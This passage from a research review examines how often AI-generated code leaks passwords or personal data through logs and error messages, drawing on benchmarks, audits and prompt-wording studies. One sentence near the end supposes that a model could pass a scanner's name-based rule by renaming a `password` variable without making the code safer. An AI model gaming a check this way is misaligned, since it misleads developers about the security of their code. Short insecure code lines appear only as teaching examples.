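They discuss 12 of the 31 classes by number, but not CWE-532, CWE-209 or CWE-359, and their discussion gives no rate for those three. In every family, the newest main model wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first did. Among the newest main models, with one attempt per task, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

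The results for individual weaknesses don't show that leaks have become rarer too. OpenAI's newest models were worse than GPT-4o at avoiding out-of-bounds memory reads. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model in its generation, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 classes with the highest failure rates. The failure rate for log injection stayed close to the maximum in every family and generation. An improvement in the total is therefore weak evidence that any weakness not reported separately has improved.

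Failure rates also varied between languages. When a task involved checking a digital signature, 73% of working Go functions failed the security test, compared with 4% of working Python functions. The researchers traced the difference to the Python library, which requires the programmer to name the algorithm, while the Go functions accepted too many algorithms. They conclude that models tend to take the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers. Returning `str(e)` is a very short way to handle an error in Python, which might help explain why Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found CWE-209 so often there. But none of these tests compared how models handle the same error in different languages.

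A class-level rate from CWEval would also be hard to generalise. Santos de Moura and colleagues warn that several classes have only one or two tasks.

### Why so few tasks concern leaks

One reason may be that researchers often choose tasks from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. CWE-200 was on the 2021 list, in twentieth place, and on the 2024 list, but the narrower classes CWE-532, CWE-209 and CWE-359 were on neither. A team that follows the list may therefore write a few tasks about exposed information in general but none that test logs.

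*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 1,080 programs that GPT models had written for two benchmarks, SecurityEval and LLMSecEval. Each task in those benchmarks targets one CWE class, and the study kept only the tasks that corresponded to the CWE Top 25. Reviewers read 108 of the programs and recorded whether each contained its target weakness. This narrows the results, because an error-message leak in a program written to test for SQL injection wouldn't affect that program's label.

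*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used both CodeQL and GPT-4o to look for the top 25 weaknesses. GPT-4o checked for six classes that are hard for a static scanner to find, including SQL injection, missing authentication and poorly protected credentials. None of the six was a leak class, although it is also hard for a scanner to judge whether data is sensitive.

Benchmarks that cover more classes can still obscure how often models leak data, because their headline scores combine many weaknesses. SeCodePLT, for example, sorts its tasks into 44 risk categories. If leaks were one of 44 equally weighted categories, a model that went from never leaking to always leaking would lose only about 2.3 percentage points. Readers need the result for each class and the number of tasks it is based on.

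The table shows the rates closest to the three leak classes. "No task" means no task targeted the class, and "none given" means the researchers gave no rate for it in their discussion of the results.

| Test | Newest model tested | How researchers judged programs | CWE-532 | CWE-209 | CWE-359 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot preview, August 2021 | Reading the code | No task | 4 of 20 distinct programs (20%), labelled CWE-200 | 10 of 12 distinct programs (83%), labelled CWE-200; a leak only if the database holds full numbers and others can open the page |
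| Vero and colleagues | o3-mini, early 2025 | Attacking a running server | No task | No task | No task |
| Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues | GPT-5, August 2025 | CodeQL and reading the code | None given | 21.7% of Python findings and 8.5% of Java findings; no rate per program | None given |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Running a function on a harmful input | None given | None given | None given |

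### Why log injection results are not leak rates

Several tests do include logs, and models do very badly on them. But these tests measure log injection (CWE-117). Two lines written for illustration show the difference:

```python
log.info("login failed: " + username)                    # CWE-117
log.info("login failed: %r, %r", username, password)     # CWE-532
```

The first line lets an attacker forge a log entry by putting a line break in the username. The second line prevents this because `%r` writes a line break as the visible characters `\n`, but that line also writes the user's password to the log. The second line would therefore pass a test for log injection and fail a test for leaked passwords, while the first would do the reverse.

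The log task in BaxBench is to write a server that accepts messages from users and saves them in a text file, one per line. Without a security reminder in the prompt, 91% of DeepSeek-R1's working servers and essentially all of those by the other ten models let an attacker add false entries. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same mistake in Python functions by newer models, which copied the message into the log without removing line breaks.

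Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, reported in 2026 that models passed only 12.43% of its CWE-117 tasks, which test whether code prevents forged log entries. Because the company has a commercial interest in the subject, its result is weaker evidence than an independent test, although the two independent tests also found very high failure rates. The failure rate of about 88% doesn't measure how often generated code leaks data into logs, since a model could pass every task and still write code that logs passwords.

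Log injection results show that models often write code that copies a user's text into a log unchanged. If that text contained a password, copying it would leak the password. But the program in the BaxBench task is supposed to save the user's message. A leak test would have to include sensitive data that the program has no reason to log, such as the password in a login request, and then check whether it appears in the log.

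## How often do these leaks appear in generated code from real projects?

The most thorough recent evidence is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), which audited 200 web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely and that their owners had put online. The audit confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, including 64 security logging failures, which affected 28.5% of the applications, and 41 mishandled exceptions, which affected 16%.

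These percentages are not leak rates, because both categories include faults that expose no data, and Deng and colleagues don't give counts by CWE number. Two other studies count scanner alerts for CWE-532 (sensitive data in logs) and CWE-209 (sensitive data in error messages), but they do so only for Java functions, and nobody checked the alerts one by one.

### How the auditors chose the applications

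In "vibe coding", a person describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. Deng and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for traces of two such tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves a configuration folder called `.claude`. Lovable is a platform that builds applications from descriptions.

The search produced 74,800 repositories. The researchers removed tutorials, examples and repositories that were too small, too large or poorly documented, which left 38,078. They then kept only those in which an AI agent had made the first commit (a saved set of changes), made at least 90% of all commits and written at least 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, of which 96% were web applications. Of the web applications, 984 had a working public address, and the researchers drew their 200 at random from these.

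Because of the 90% threshold, human programmers probably wrote few of the faults. However, the commit markers identify the tool rather than the model, so they date the code only roughly. Most of the code is probably from 2025 or 2026, since Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025.

### How they confirmed a vulnerability

Deng and colleagues had AI agents audit each application four times. They used two agents (Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex) and ran each with two sets of security instructions. The agents often reported the same fault in different words. With help from AI, the researchers merged the duplicates and dropped any fault that a human had introduced.

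Another agent then tested whether an attacker could exploit each remaining fault. It traced whether a user's input could reach the faulty line and looked for checks that would stop it. It also tried to build a harmless request that would trigger the fault on the live website. Two of the researchers then independently read the code and examined the website, and they kept a fault only if both judged it exploitable.

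| Stage | Faults left |
|---|---|
| Four AI audits of each application | 11,150 reports |
| Merging duplicates and dropping human faults | 2,125 |
| An agent tests whether each fault is exploitable | 1,287 |
| Two researchers both judge it exploitable | 1,186 |

The agent's test removed about 39% of the candidates, and the human reviewers removed another 8% of what remained.

### Too much logging and too little

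The reviewers sorted the vulnerabilities by the OWASP Top Ten, whose categories are broader than single CWE classes. The logging category includes writing passwords to a log (CWE-532), but also log injection and keeping no record of failed logins, which can let an attack go unnoticed. The exceptions category includes error messages that reveal too much (CWE-209), but also programs that crash on unexpected input or let a user in when a security check fails.

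Deng and colleagues do give the location and severity of the faults:

| | Security logging failures | Mishandled exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (runs in the browser) | 41 | 22 |
| Back end (runs on the server) | 21 | 19 |
| Configuration | 2 | 0 |
| Critical severity | 0 | 0 |
| High severity | 10 | 8 |
| Medium severity | 21 | 20 |
| Low severity | 33 | 13 |
| Total | 64 | 41 |

About half of the logging failures were rated low severity, compared with 9% of all vulnerabilities in the audit. A server log containing users' plaintext passwords would probably be rated higher, which suggests that few of these 33 failures are leaks of that kind.

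Nearly two thirds of the 64 logging failures were in front-end code, where a log call usually writes to the browser's console on the user's own device. If the call logs the user's access token, another person would need access to that browser to read it. Only 21 of the failures were in server code, where a log call can collect every user's data in one place.

The broad categories create much more uncertainty here than sampling error does. With 200 applications, the 95% interval is about 23% to 35% for the logging category and 12% to 22% for exceptions. But even if the reviewers filed every log leak under logging, the share of applications with a confirmed log leak could be anywhere from zero to 28.5%.

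The audit doesn't give a rate for CWE-359 (exposed private information) either. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information. Deng and colleagues attribute this to broken access control, their largest category, with 339 faults in 64% of the applications. That category includes both exposed personal data and other failures to check what a user is allowed to do.

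### Would a log leak have passed the test?

Counting only faults that could be exploited on a live website probably excluded some log leaks. If the testing agent sent the clinic's leaking handler a symptom report with an invented password, the server would reply that it had saved the report, without showing that it had also logged the password. The agent could see the log call in the source code, but it couldn't show from outside that anyone unauthorised could read the log.

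The leak through the error message is easier to confirm because the agent can send a request that causes an error and look for the exception's text in the reply. The audit is therefore probably better at finding leaks through error messages (CWE-209) than leaks through logs (CWE-532).

Twenty-one logging faults on the server remained after the test. Some of these may have been log injection, which an attacker can trigger from outside. Deng and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether a logging failure was exploitable, so it's unclear how many log leaks they discarded.

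To check whether the method missed vulnerabilities in general, two outside security researchers audited 20 of the repositories without seeing the results. They found nothing that the method had missed. By the rule of three, the share of repositories with a missed vulnerability could still be as high as 15%. The method also found 95.7% of the known faults in Juice Shop, a web shop that OWASP built to be insecure. Neither check measures how well the method finds log leaks. If the outside researchers, like the method, looked for exploitable faults, they would have missed the same leaks.

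### Why whole applications have high rates

A model has many more chances to leak data when it writes a whole application than when it writes a single function. The median repository among the 9,041 had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files. In the audit, applications with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.13 vulnerabilities, while those with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.38.

A rare mistake can therefore affect many applications. If each function had a 0.3% chance of leaking data through a log, independently of the others, an application with 100 functions would have a 26% chance of containing at least one leak (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). This is why the 28.5% can't be compared directly with a rate per function or per file.

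The audit's rates also can't be compared directly with OWASP's figures for software in general. OWASP reports logging failures in 3.91% of applications and mishandled exceptions in 2.95%. The audit's rates are about seven and five times as high, respectively. Deng and colleagues print OWASP's figures beside their own but warn that the two datasets differ in scope and in how faults were found. An audit by four agents with access to the source code may find faults that other methods miss.

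Deng and colleagues traced 658 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities (55.5%) to security requirements that the user hadn't stated. They note that code that ignores such requirements often still appears to work. They don't say how many logging failures had this cause, but someone describing an application would rarely think to mention that passwords should be kept out of its logs.

### Files that developers credit to AI

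Generated code is harder to identify in projects that people wrote mostly themselves. Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments crediting an AI tool. Of the 7,117 files they studied, 12.1% had at least one weakness with a CWE number. They found 4,241 weaknesses in total, of 77 types.

The paper gives no count for CWE-532, CWE-209 or CWE-359. An appendix lists up to five of the most common weaknesses for each tool and language, and none of the three is included. Log injection appears in the list for ChatGPT's TypeScript code.

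The longer lists still show the most often each leak class could have occurred. In ChatGPT's JavaScript files, the fifth most common weakness occurred 59 times, or 4.3% of the total for those files, so no leak class can have occurred more often than that. In ChatGPT's Python files, each leak class made up at most 5.75% of the occurrences. The real figures could be much lower, or zero.

Many of the findings behind the 12.1% are about untidy code. In Copilot's Python files, 136 of the 238 occurrences (57%) were values that the program stored but never used. Another 27 came from code that detected an error and did nothing about it, and 24 came from code that caught every kind of error at once.

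The findings on error handling show that it was often crude, but not whether it leaked anything. Code that catches and ignores an error hides the problem from everyone, whereas the clinic's handler leaked the error's text by sending it to the user.

Comments are an imperfect way to identify generated code. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that their files come disproportionately from students, less experienced programmers and carefully documented projects. A comment may also apply to only one function in a long file. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything from the comment onwards as generated, but the first security-relevant finding was a median of 43 lines below the comment, so a person may well have written the faulty line.

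Some comments may not be about who wrote the code. The search phrases included "use ChatGPT", which would also match a comment such as "use ChatGPT to summarise the text" in a program that sends text to ChatGPT. Schreiber and Tippe checked samples by hand when they chose their phrases, but they don't report what share of the final files were misattributed.

Deng and colleagues avoid most of these problems by using the commit history, which records who or what made each change. But they could do this only for projects where an agent wrote nearly everything. Neither team has a comparable set of human-written programs, so we can't tell from their results whether generated code leaks more.

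### Generated and human-written functions

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) made that comparison in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* for 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from open-source projects. Like Improta and colleagues in their later study, they paired each human function with versions that models wrote for the same task. They scanned every version with Semgrep, using all of its April 2025 security rules for the two languages.

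The generated functions are first drafts written for tasks from real projects, not code taken from those projects. The ChatGPT functions date from April 2023, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder are models from 2023 and 2024.

In Java, CWE-532 was the most common weakness for every author, human or model. The table shows the number of alerts, with the rate per 1,000 functions in brackets.

| Author of the Java code | CWE-532 alerts | CWE-209 alerts | Functions with a finding of any kind |
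|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 3,736 (16.8) | 582 (2.6) | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 6,915 (31.2) | 1,238 (5.6) | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 30,031 (135.4) | 4,549 (20.5) | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 9,271 (41.8) | 1,001 (4.5) | 6.1% |

Code from all three models had more alerts than the human developers' code in both classes. DeepSeek-Coder's code had more than four times as many CWE-532 alerts as ChatGPT's, so a single figure for "AI-generated code" would depend heavily on the choice of models.

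One function can raise several alerts, so these figures give only an upper limit on the share of functions with a CWE-532 alert. If every alert came from a different function, that share would be 1.7% for human developers, 3.1% for ChatGPT, 4.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 13.5% for DeepSeek-Coder.

ChatGPT's code had almost twice as many CWE-532 alerts as human code for the same tasks, but these alerts made up a smaller share of its findings (23%, compared with 32% for human code). Comparing only the shares would therefore wrongly suggest that human code had more of them.

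The models' functions were also shorter, so the gap is larger per line of code. Based on the average function lengths that Improta and colleagues report, human Java code had roughly 1.2 CWE-532 alerts per 1,000 lines, compared with 3.5 for ChatGPT, 6.1 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 17.8 for DeepSeek-Coder. The rate per function is probably more useful to a developer deciding whether to let a model write a particular function.

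DeepSeek-Coder's rates would be even higher if they didn't count the 19,071 Java tasks for which it returned no code. Excluding those tasks raises its rate from 135 to 148 CWE-532 alerts per 1,000 functions.

### Do the alerts mean leaks?

Other results from the same functions cast doubt on how often CWE-532 alerts, which are meant to flag the logging of sensitive data, are correct.

Cotroneo and colleagues also ran PMD, a code-quality scanner, on the Java code. One of its rules flags calls to `System.out.println`, which programmers often use to print debugging text to the console. PMD flagged 10,428 of these calls in ChatGPT's code, 13,329 in Qwen2.5-Coder's and 37,986 in DeepSeek-Coder's. The models rank in the same order for CWE-532 alerts from Semgrep, which raised between 6.6 and 7.9 alerts for every ten print calls that PMD flagged.

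Three models are too few to prove a connection, but the pattern is what one would expect if some of the Semgrep rules matched print calls whatever they printed. In that case, the following two lines might count equally:

```java
System.out.println("Finished sorting");
System.out.println("Password: " + password);
```

The severity ratings support a similar doubt. Semgrep gives its top two ratings to patterns that are risky whatever code surrounds them, and lower ratings to patterns whose risk depends on context. Improta and colleagues report 1,409 findings of all types with the top two ratings in Qwen2.5-Coder's Java code. Even if all of these were CWE-532, about 85% or more of that model's 9,271 CWE-532 alerts would have a lower rating. By the same reasoning, so would at least two thirds of DeepSeek-Coder's CWE-532 alerts.

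Improta and colleagues give two reasons to trust the comparison anyway. They inspected a random sample of findings and saw no rule that systematically misfired. They also argue that a rule's false alarms affect all authors equally, so they cancel out when authors are compared.

Neither reason is conclusive for logs. The inspection checked whether flagged code matched the rule's pattern, so a harmless print call would pass if the pattern were simply a print call. The false alarms would cancel out only if people and models wrote similar amounts of harmless code that triggers the rule. If models print more debugging messages than people do, they will get more false alarms. Improta and colleagues acknowledge that this problem can arise when a rule's accuracy depends on an author's style.

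There is some evidence that humans and models log in different styles. The second most common PMD finding in the human Java code, with about 14,000 cases, was a log call that builds its message without first checking whether logging is on. It isn't among the five most common findings for any of the models. So the human developers logged a good deal, but often through a logging library. The models saw only a function's description and first line, so they couldn't know which library the project used, and a print call works anywhere.

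The human code also came from a collection that favoured popular projects, where other developers may already have found and removed leaks. The generated functions had no such review. Because the results compare a model's first drafts with code that people had chosen to publish, they probably overstate the difference between a model's first drafts and a person's.

Together, the Java counts are good evidence that these older models wrote more code that Semgrep flags as leak-related, but much weaker evidence of how many passwords or personal details that code would have logged.

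### Languages and classes without a count

The published counts for Python cover only ten weaknesses, chosen from the most common in each author's code. They do not include CWE-532, CWE-209 or CWE-359. The Java list also omits CWE-359.

A class missing from the chart may still have had leaks. The 2025 chart prints a zero where a code author had some findings but too few for that author's top ten. For example, it shows zero cases of CWE-754 (failing to check for unusual conditions) in DeepSeek-Coder's Python code, but Improta and colleagues later reported 528. The Python leak classes could likewise have hundreds of alerts each.

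Improta and colleagues (2026) added 280,518 C functions. Memory-handling weaknesses dominate in these functions, and none of the three leak classes is among the ten weaknesses listed. For Python and Java, they reused the functions from 2025, so their identical counts do not independently confirm the earlier results.

Improta and colleagues ran a small test of a newer model, gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They gave it 1,000 of the Java tasks and 1,000 of the Python tasks that ChatGPT had completed, and it wrote fewer vulnerable functions than ChatGPT in both languages. They don't say whether it logged less sensitive data, but the result is a reason not to apply the 2023 rates to current models. In their CQBench test of Claude Opus 4.8, the security findings were mostly about injection and concurrency (faults that arise when parts of a program run at the same time).

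### How much agents log

An agent that works inside a project can see how the project logs, unlike a model that sees only one function's description. Researchers compared the logging in 4,550 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) by coding agents with that of human developers. In 58.4% of the repositories, agents added or changed logging less often than humans did. But where both added log calls, the agents wrote about 30% more of them per 1,000 lines of code.

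The number of log calls affects exposure, because each call is another chance to write something sensitive. But it is not a leak rate, which also depends on what the calls contain:

leaks per 1,000 lines = log calls per 1,000 lines × share of log calls that leak

In a hypothetical example, human developers write 10 log calls per 1,000 lines and agents write 13. If 2% of the calls leak in both cases, the agents' code has 0.26 leaks per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.20 in the human code, or 30% more. If only 1.5% of the agents' calls leak, their code has 0.195 leaks per 1,000 lines, slightly fewer than the human code. Agents that write 30% more log calls than humans therefore leak less per line if their share of leaking calls is more than about 23% lower than the human share.

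The content of a log call matters much more than such a difference in volume. A single call like the one in the clinic's leaking handler exposes the password of everyone who sends a request. To measure leaks in pull requests, researchers would have to check which values each new call writes.

Writing fewer log calls isn't necessarily safer either. An application that doesn't log failed logins can't leak passwords in those log entries, but its owner can't see when someone is guessing passwords. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, both this application and one that logs the passwords could count as having a security logging failure.

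## How does the wording of the prompt change the rate?

More than half of the vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues confirmed came from security requirements the user hadn't stated. Users can state them by asking for secure code, naming the weaknesses to avoid or showing the model a scanner's alerts, but the results so far are mixed. Asking for secure code did not reduce security findings in a comparison of 16,000 programs, and vague or mistyped requests sometimes made code less secure. None of the experiments below gives a separate rate for sensitive data in logs (CWE-532), sensitive data in error messages (CWE-209) or exposed private information (CWE-359), so they offer only indirect evidence about leaks.

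### What users ask for

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied code from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from between April 2023 and May 2024. Of 837,989 conversations, 82,843 contained code that ChatGPT wrote. About three quarters of these used versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rest used GPT-4.

The users rarely mentioned security. An automatic classifier labelled 21 opening requests in English as about secure coding, compared with 8,017 as requests for new code. The corpus therefore mostly shows what ChatGPT wrote when users didn't ask for secure code.

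The researchers scanned the code with OpenGrep, an open-source scanner, using 648 security rules for six programming languages. It flagged code in 1,562 conversations. They give the total as 48,391 conversations, which would make the rate 3.2%. But they also give 48,391 as the number of conversations labelled as English, and only 1,214 of the flagged conversations were in English. Dividing 1,562 by all 82,843 conversations with code gives 1.9%.

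Neither figure is a leak rate. Khanmohammadi and colleagues publish counts for weak hashing, SQL injection, weak random numbers, unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data) and memory errors, but not for any of the three leak classes.

A search of the conversations found real API keys or similar credentials in 111 of them. In 84 of these, the user had supplied the secret. Pasting a key into a chat exposes it to whoever stores the conversation, and a model that copies the key into a program creates a hard-coded credential. Neither exposure shows whether the program would write the key to a log.

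### Asking for secure code

*An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Codestral and Llama 3.1) on the same 200 tasks in C, C++, Java and Python. Each model wrote one program for every combination of task, language and prompt.

The plain prompt contained only the task. A second version began with a request to write "a secure code". A third told the model to work in steps, including identifying security requirements and reviewing the finished code line by line. The most detailed version added a list of CWE entries relevant to the task to these steps. The researchers scanned the programs with SonarQube, a static scanner, and two software engineers reviewed a sample of its findings.

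The table adds up their results across all models and languages. Each row covers 4,000 programs.

| Prompt | Programs with a finding | Findings | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 161 (4.0%) | 202 | 1.64 |
| Request for secure code | 175 (4.4%) | 241 | 1.81 |
| Security steps | 181 (4.5%) | 228 | 1.67 |
| Security steps and a list of CWE entries | 203 (5.1%) | 258 | 1.75 |

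Every security prompt produced at least as many findings as the plain prompt. The largest increase was in Java, where the simple request for secure code raised findings from 59 to 92. Kharma and colleagues note that the overall increase with this prompt contradicts earlier results from Tony and colleagues (2025) in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*.

They tested each model and language separately and found no statistically significant differences. Each test compared only 200 programs per prompt, of which 3 to 19 had a finding, so it could easily miss a real effect. Pooling the programs doesn't show a benefit either. If the programs were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of asking for secure code would run from a fall of about 0.5 percentage points to a rise of about 1.2. A large improvement in the overall rate is therefore unlikely for these models and tasks.

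Even so, a large change in a rare class, such as passwords in logs, would barely move the overall rate.

### Naming the weaknesses

Of these experiments, the one that listed CWE entries in the prompt comes closest to testing the effect of warning a model about leaks. The model first chose labels for the task from 16 categories, including "Logging" and "Error Handling". A program then added the weaknesses filed under those labels to the prompt. A task that involved logging could therefore have come with a warning about CWE-532.

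The tasks also included some that the researchers had labelled CWE-532 or CWE-209, but they published counts only for the most common classes in each language, mostly weak encryption and hard-coded passwords. In Python, the fifth most common class under the CWE-aware prompt had three findings in 1,000 programs, so neither leak class can have had more than three. The corresponding limit in Java is nine. These limits apply only to leaks that SonarQube reported.

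The CWE-aware prompt changed which weaknesses appeared. Compared with the plain prompt, findings for one kind of race condition in C rose from 3 to 13, while those for a general class of memory errors fell from 11 to 7. In Java, findings for unsafe XML file handling fell from 9 to 5, but those for hard-coded passwords rose from 14 to 21.

Kharma and colleagues measured these shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes of weaknesses are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. Python had the highest average of the four languages, at 0.147, while C++ averaged 0.040. But the plain prompt produced only 21 findings in Python across all five models, or about four per model. Two sets of four findings can differ a lot by chance, so the Python shift may be partly noise.

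An explicit rule such as "do not log personal data" might work better than a list of weaknesses, because it states what the model should not do. Developers can put such a rule in a prompt or in a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before each task. None of the experiments described here tested either approach. Agents might not obey the rule, since they failed to follow 67% of requests about logging in the study of 4,550 pull requests.

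To follow the rule "do not log personal data", a model has to recognise personal data, which is harder when a variable has an uninformative name, like `body` in the clinic's leaking handler. "Never log a request body" would be easier to follow and check, but it wouldn't stop the model from extracting the symptoms and logging them separately.

### Showing the model a scanner's alerts

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also sent five newer models 1,126 real requests from their corpus, chosen because OpenGrep had flagged the code that ChatGPT wrote in response. The models were gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Command A and Command R7B from Cohere, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba, all released between December 2024 and August 2025.

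Each model received every request in four versions:

- The original request, with an instruction to put the answer in one code block.
- The request with an instruction to act as a security researcher.
- The request with a warning that "this code has a security issue".
- The request with a list of OpenGrep's findings.

The findings apparently came from ChatGPT's earlier code, since the new model had not yet written anything. They therefore work more like a warning about mistakes that another model made on the same task. Normally, a model writes a program, sees the scanner's alerts about it and revises it.

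Including OpenGrep's findings in the prompt gave the lowest risk score for most models. With those findings, gpt-oss-20b scored 1.57, Command R7B 1.62 and Command A 1.80. The Qwen model had the highest score in the experiment, 2.28, with the original request. Telling the model to act as a security researcher didn't reliably help, and Command A scored 2.09 with that instruction.

These scores measure the average severity of the findings, not how often they occur. The researchers gave each finding a weight of 5 for high severity, 3 for medium or 1 for low, and calculated

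risk score = sum of the weights / number of findings.

Information leakage has a weight of 3, and hard-coded secrets have a weight of 5. Suppose a model's programs contain four hard-coded passwords and no other findings, for a score of 5. With a new prompt, the model stops hard-coding passwords, but four programs now log a user's password and 12 have minor faults, which have a weight of 1. The score improves from 5 to (4 × 3 + 12 × 1) / 16 = 1.5, even though the number of findings has quadrupled and the number of programs that log a password has risen from zero to four.

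The study's own measure also provides only weak evidence that the list of findings helped. In the overall test, severity differed between the four versions, but the difference between the OpenGrep version and the original request wasn't statistically significant. The security-researcher version differed significantly from both. If the groups were similar in size, this pattern suggests that asking the model to act as a security researcher produced the most severe findings on average.

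Prompt wording also had a small effect on which types of vulnerability appeared. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.12.

OpenGrep provided the warnings and also judged the results. A model might therefore avoid the flagged patterns without making its code safer. For example, if OpenGrep flagged a line that logs a variable called `password`, the model could pass a name-based rule by renaming the variable to `value`. A fairer test would use a different scanner, or people, to judge the new code.

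Some evidence supports the more usual approach of showing a model the alerts about existing code. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Fu and colleagues in which Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5% of security flaws after receiving warnings from static scanners. That figure combines many kinds of flaw.

### Clear and vague requests

Wang and colleagues tested whether clearer prompts produce safer code when none of the prompts mentions security. They wrote CWE-BENCH-PYTHON, a set of 165 Python tasks, with five for each of 33 CWE classes. Each task has four prompts of similar length, ranging from a precise specification to a vague and sometimes contradictory request of the kind a beginner might write.

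Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, wrote programs for the tasks. An automated system compared each program with an expert checklist for the relevant weakness. The rates cover only programs that did what the task required, so a program couldn't count as secure merely because it didn't work.

The researchers report rates for eight pillars, the broadest classes in MITRE's catalogue. CWE-200, and therefore all three leak classes, falls under the pillar CWE-664, which covers failures to control a resource such as a file or data. CWE-209 also falls under CWE-703, which covers failures to handle unusual conditions. The table shows the share of working programs with vulnerabilities in these two pillars and in CWE-707, which includes injection attacks. For the self-review columns, the model checked its code as a security expert and then rewrote it.

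| Pillar | Clearest prompt | Vaguest prompt | Clearest, with self-review | Vaguest, with self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-664 (control of resources) | 18.4% | 34.6% | 18.8% | 27.8% |
| CWE-703 (unusual conditions) | 23.1% | 58.6% | 28.6% | 49.4% |
| CWE-707 (injection and similar faults) | 31.3% | 30.8% | 14.6% | 19.8% |

Vague prompts greatly increased the rates for the two pillars that contain the leak classes. But these pillars also contain many other weaknesses, so the table doesn't show whether leaks became more common.

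The increase may also occur because vaguer prompts leave out instructions. By the study's definitions, prompts at the second-vaguest level omit details such as error handling, and the vaguest prompts give no technical details at all. A model given a precise specification may handle errors better because the specification includes what to do when something fails. The result is still useful to developers, but it doesn't separate the effect of clarity from the effect of the request's content.

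For the clinic's handler, a clear specification might require the server to return status 500 and the words "Could not save report" if the database fails. A model that follows it won't send the exception's text to the patient, even though the prompt never mentions security. But a clear specification can also cause a leak, for example if it includes an instruction to log the full contents of every request.

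Self-review helped much more with injection (CWE-707) than with the pillars that contain the leak classes (CWE-664 and CWE-703). With the clearest prompts, it roughly halved the rate for CWE-707, left the rate for CWE-664 almost unchanged and raised the rate for CWE-703. With the vaguest prompts, it lowered all three rates. So a general improvement after a security review is weak evidence that the review removed leaks.

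### Paraphrases and typing errors

Wang and colleagues also rewrote each prompt in two ways without changing its meaning, once with different words and sentence structures and once with the information in a different order. The rewrites made little difference to the averages. With the clearest prompts, the rate for CWE-703 was 23.1% for the original wording and about 21% for both rewrites. With the vaguest prompts, the rates ranged from 53% to 59%.

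A stable average can hide changes in individual programs. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, looked for these changes by adding tiny errors to the prompts of CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used. They replaced one character, replaced three characters or swapped a token (a word or part of a word) for a similar one. They made 18 altered versions of a prompt for each of its tokens. The prompts averaged between 100 and 146 tokens, so each had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 altered versions.

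The main test used CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B in five programming languages. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely token at every step, so that the same prompt would nearly always give the same program. When they repeated the original prompts three times, the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases, so most of the changes seen after altering a prompt were due to the alteration, not chance.

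In one example, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a Python function to unpack an archive. With the original prompt, it checked that every file would stay inside the destination folder. When the prompt had "otherwiseV" instead of "otherwise,", the model left out the check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer.

Such wording changes did more harm than good overall, but some made code safer. In another example, changing the words "user ID" led Qwen3-Coder to add a missing check on the user's input.

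A single typing error is still unlikely to change the result of most Python tasks. The study's main chart counts a weakness as affected if at least 10 altered prompts changed the result, which can be less than 1% of the versions tested. Many weaknesses passed this threshold in Python, but only a small share of the alterations to each prompt had an effect. Fewer weaknesses were affected in Go, but a larger share of the alterations changed the result for those that were.

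Sternfeld and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would write insecure code, using the model's activations after it had read the prompt but before it wrote any code. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.753 for weaknesses that the model can prevent by adding a check on untrusted input, and 0.674 for those that depend on a single choice, such as which encryption setting to use.

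The 18 weaknesses in this comparison don't include leaks through logs or error messages, but such leaks may resemble the weaknesses that depend on a single choice. For example, returning `str(exc)` instead of a fixed sentence changes only one expression near the end of a function. If so, it would be hard to predict from the prompt alone whether the generated code will leak data through an error message.

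Studies that measure a leak rate should use several wordings of each task. With only one wording, a study may find that a model logs the password in a login task when a slightly different request would have avoided it. Many of these effects of wording should cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but they matter much more when a result depends on a single task, as in the database-error scenario that Pearce and colleagues used.

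### Do fewer findings mean fewer leaks?

If a security prompt reduces the number of findings, the model may have removed the leaks, but the drop could also have other causes.

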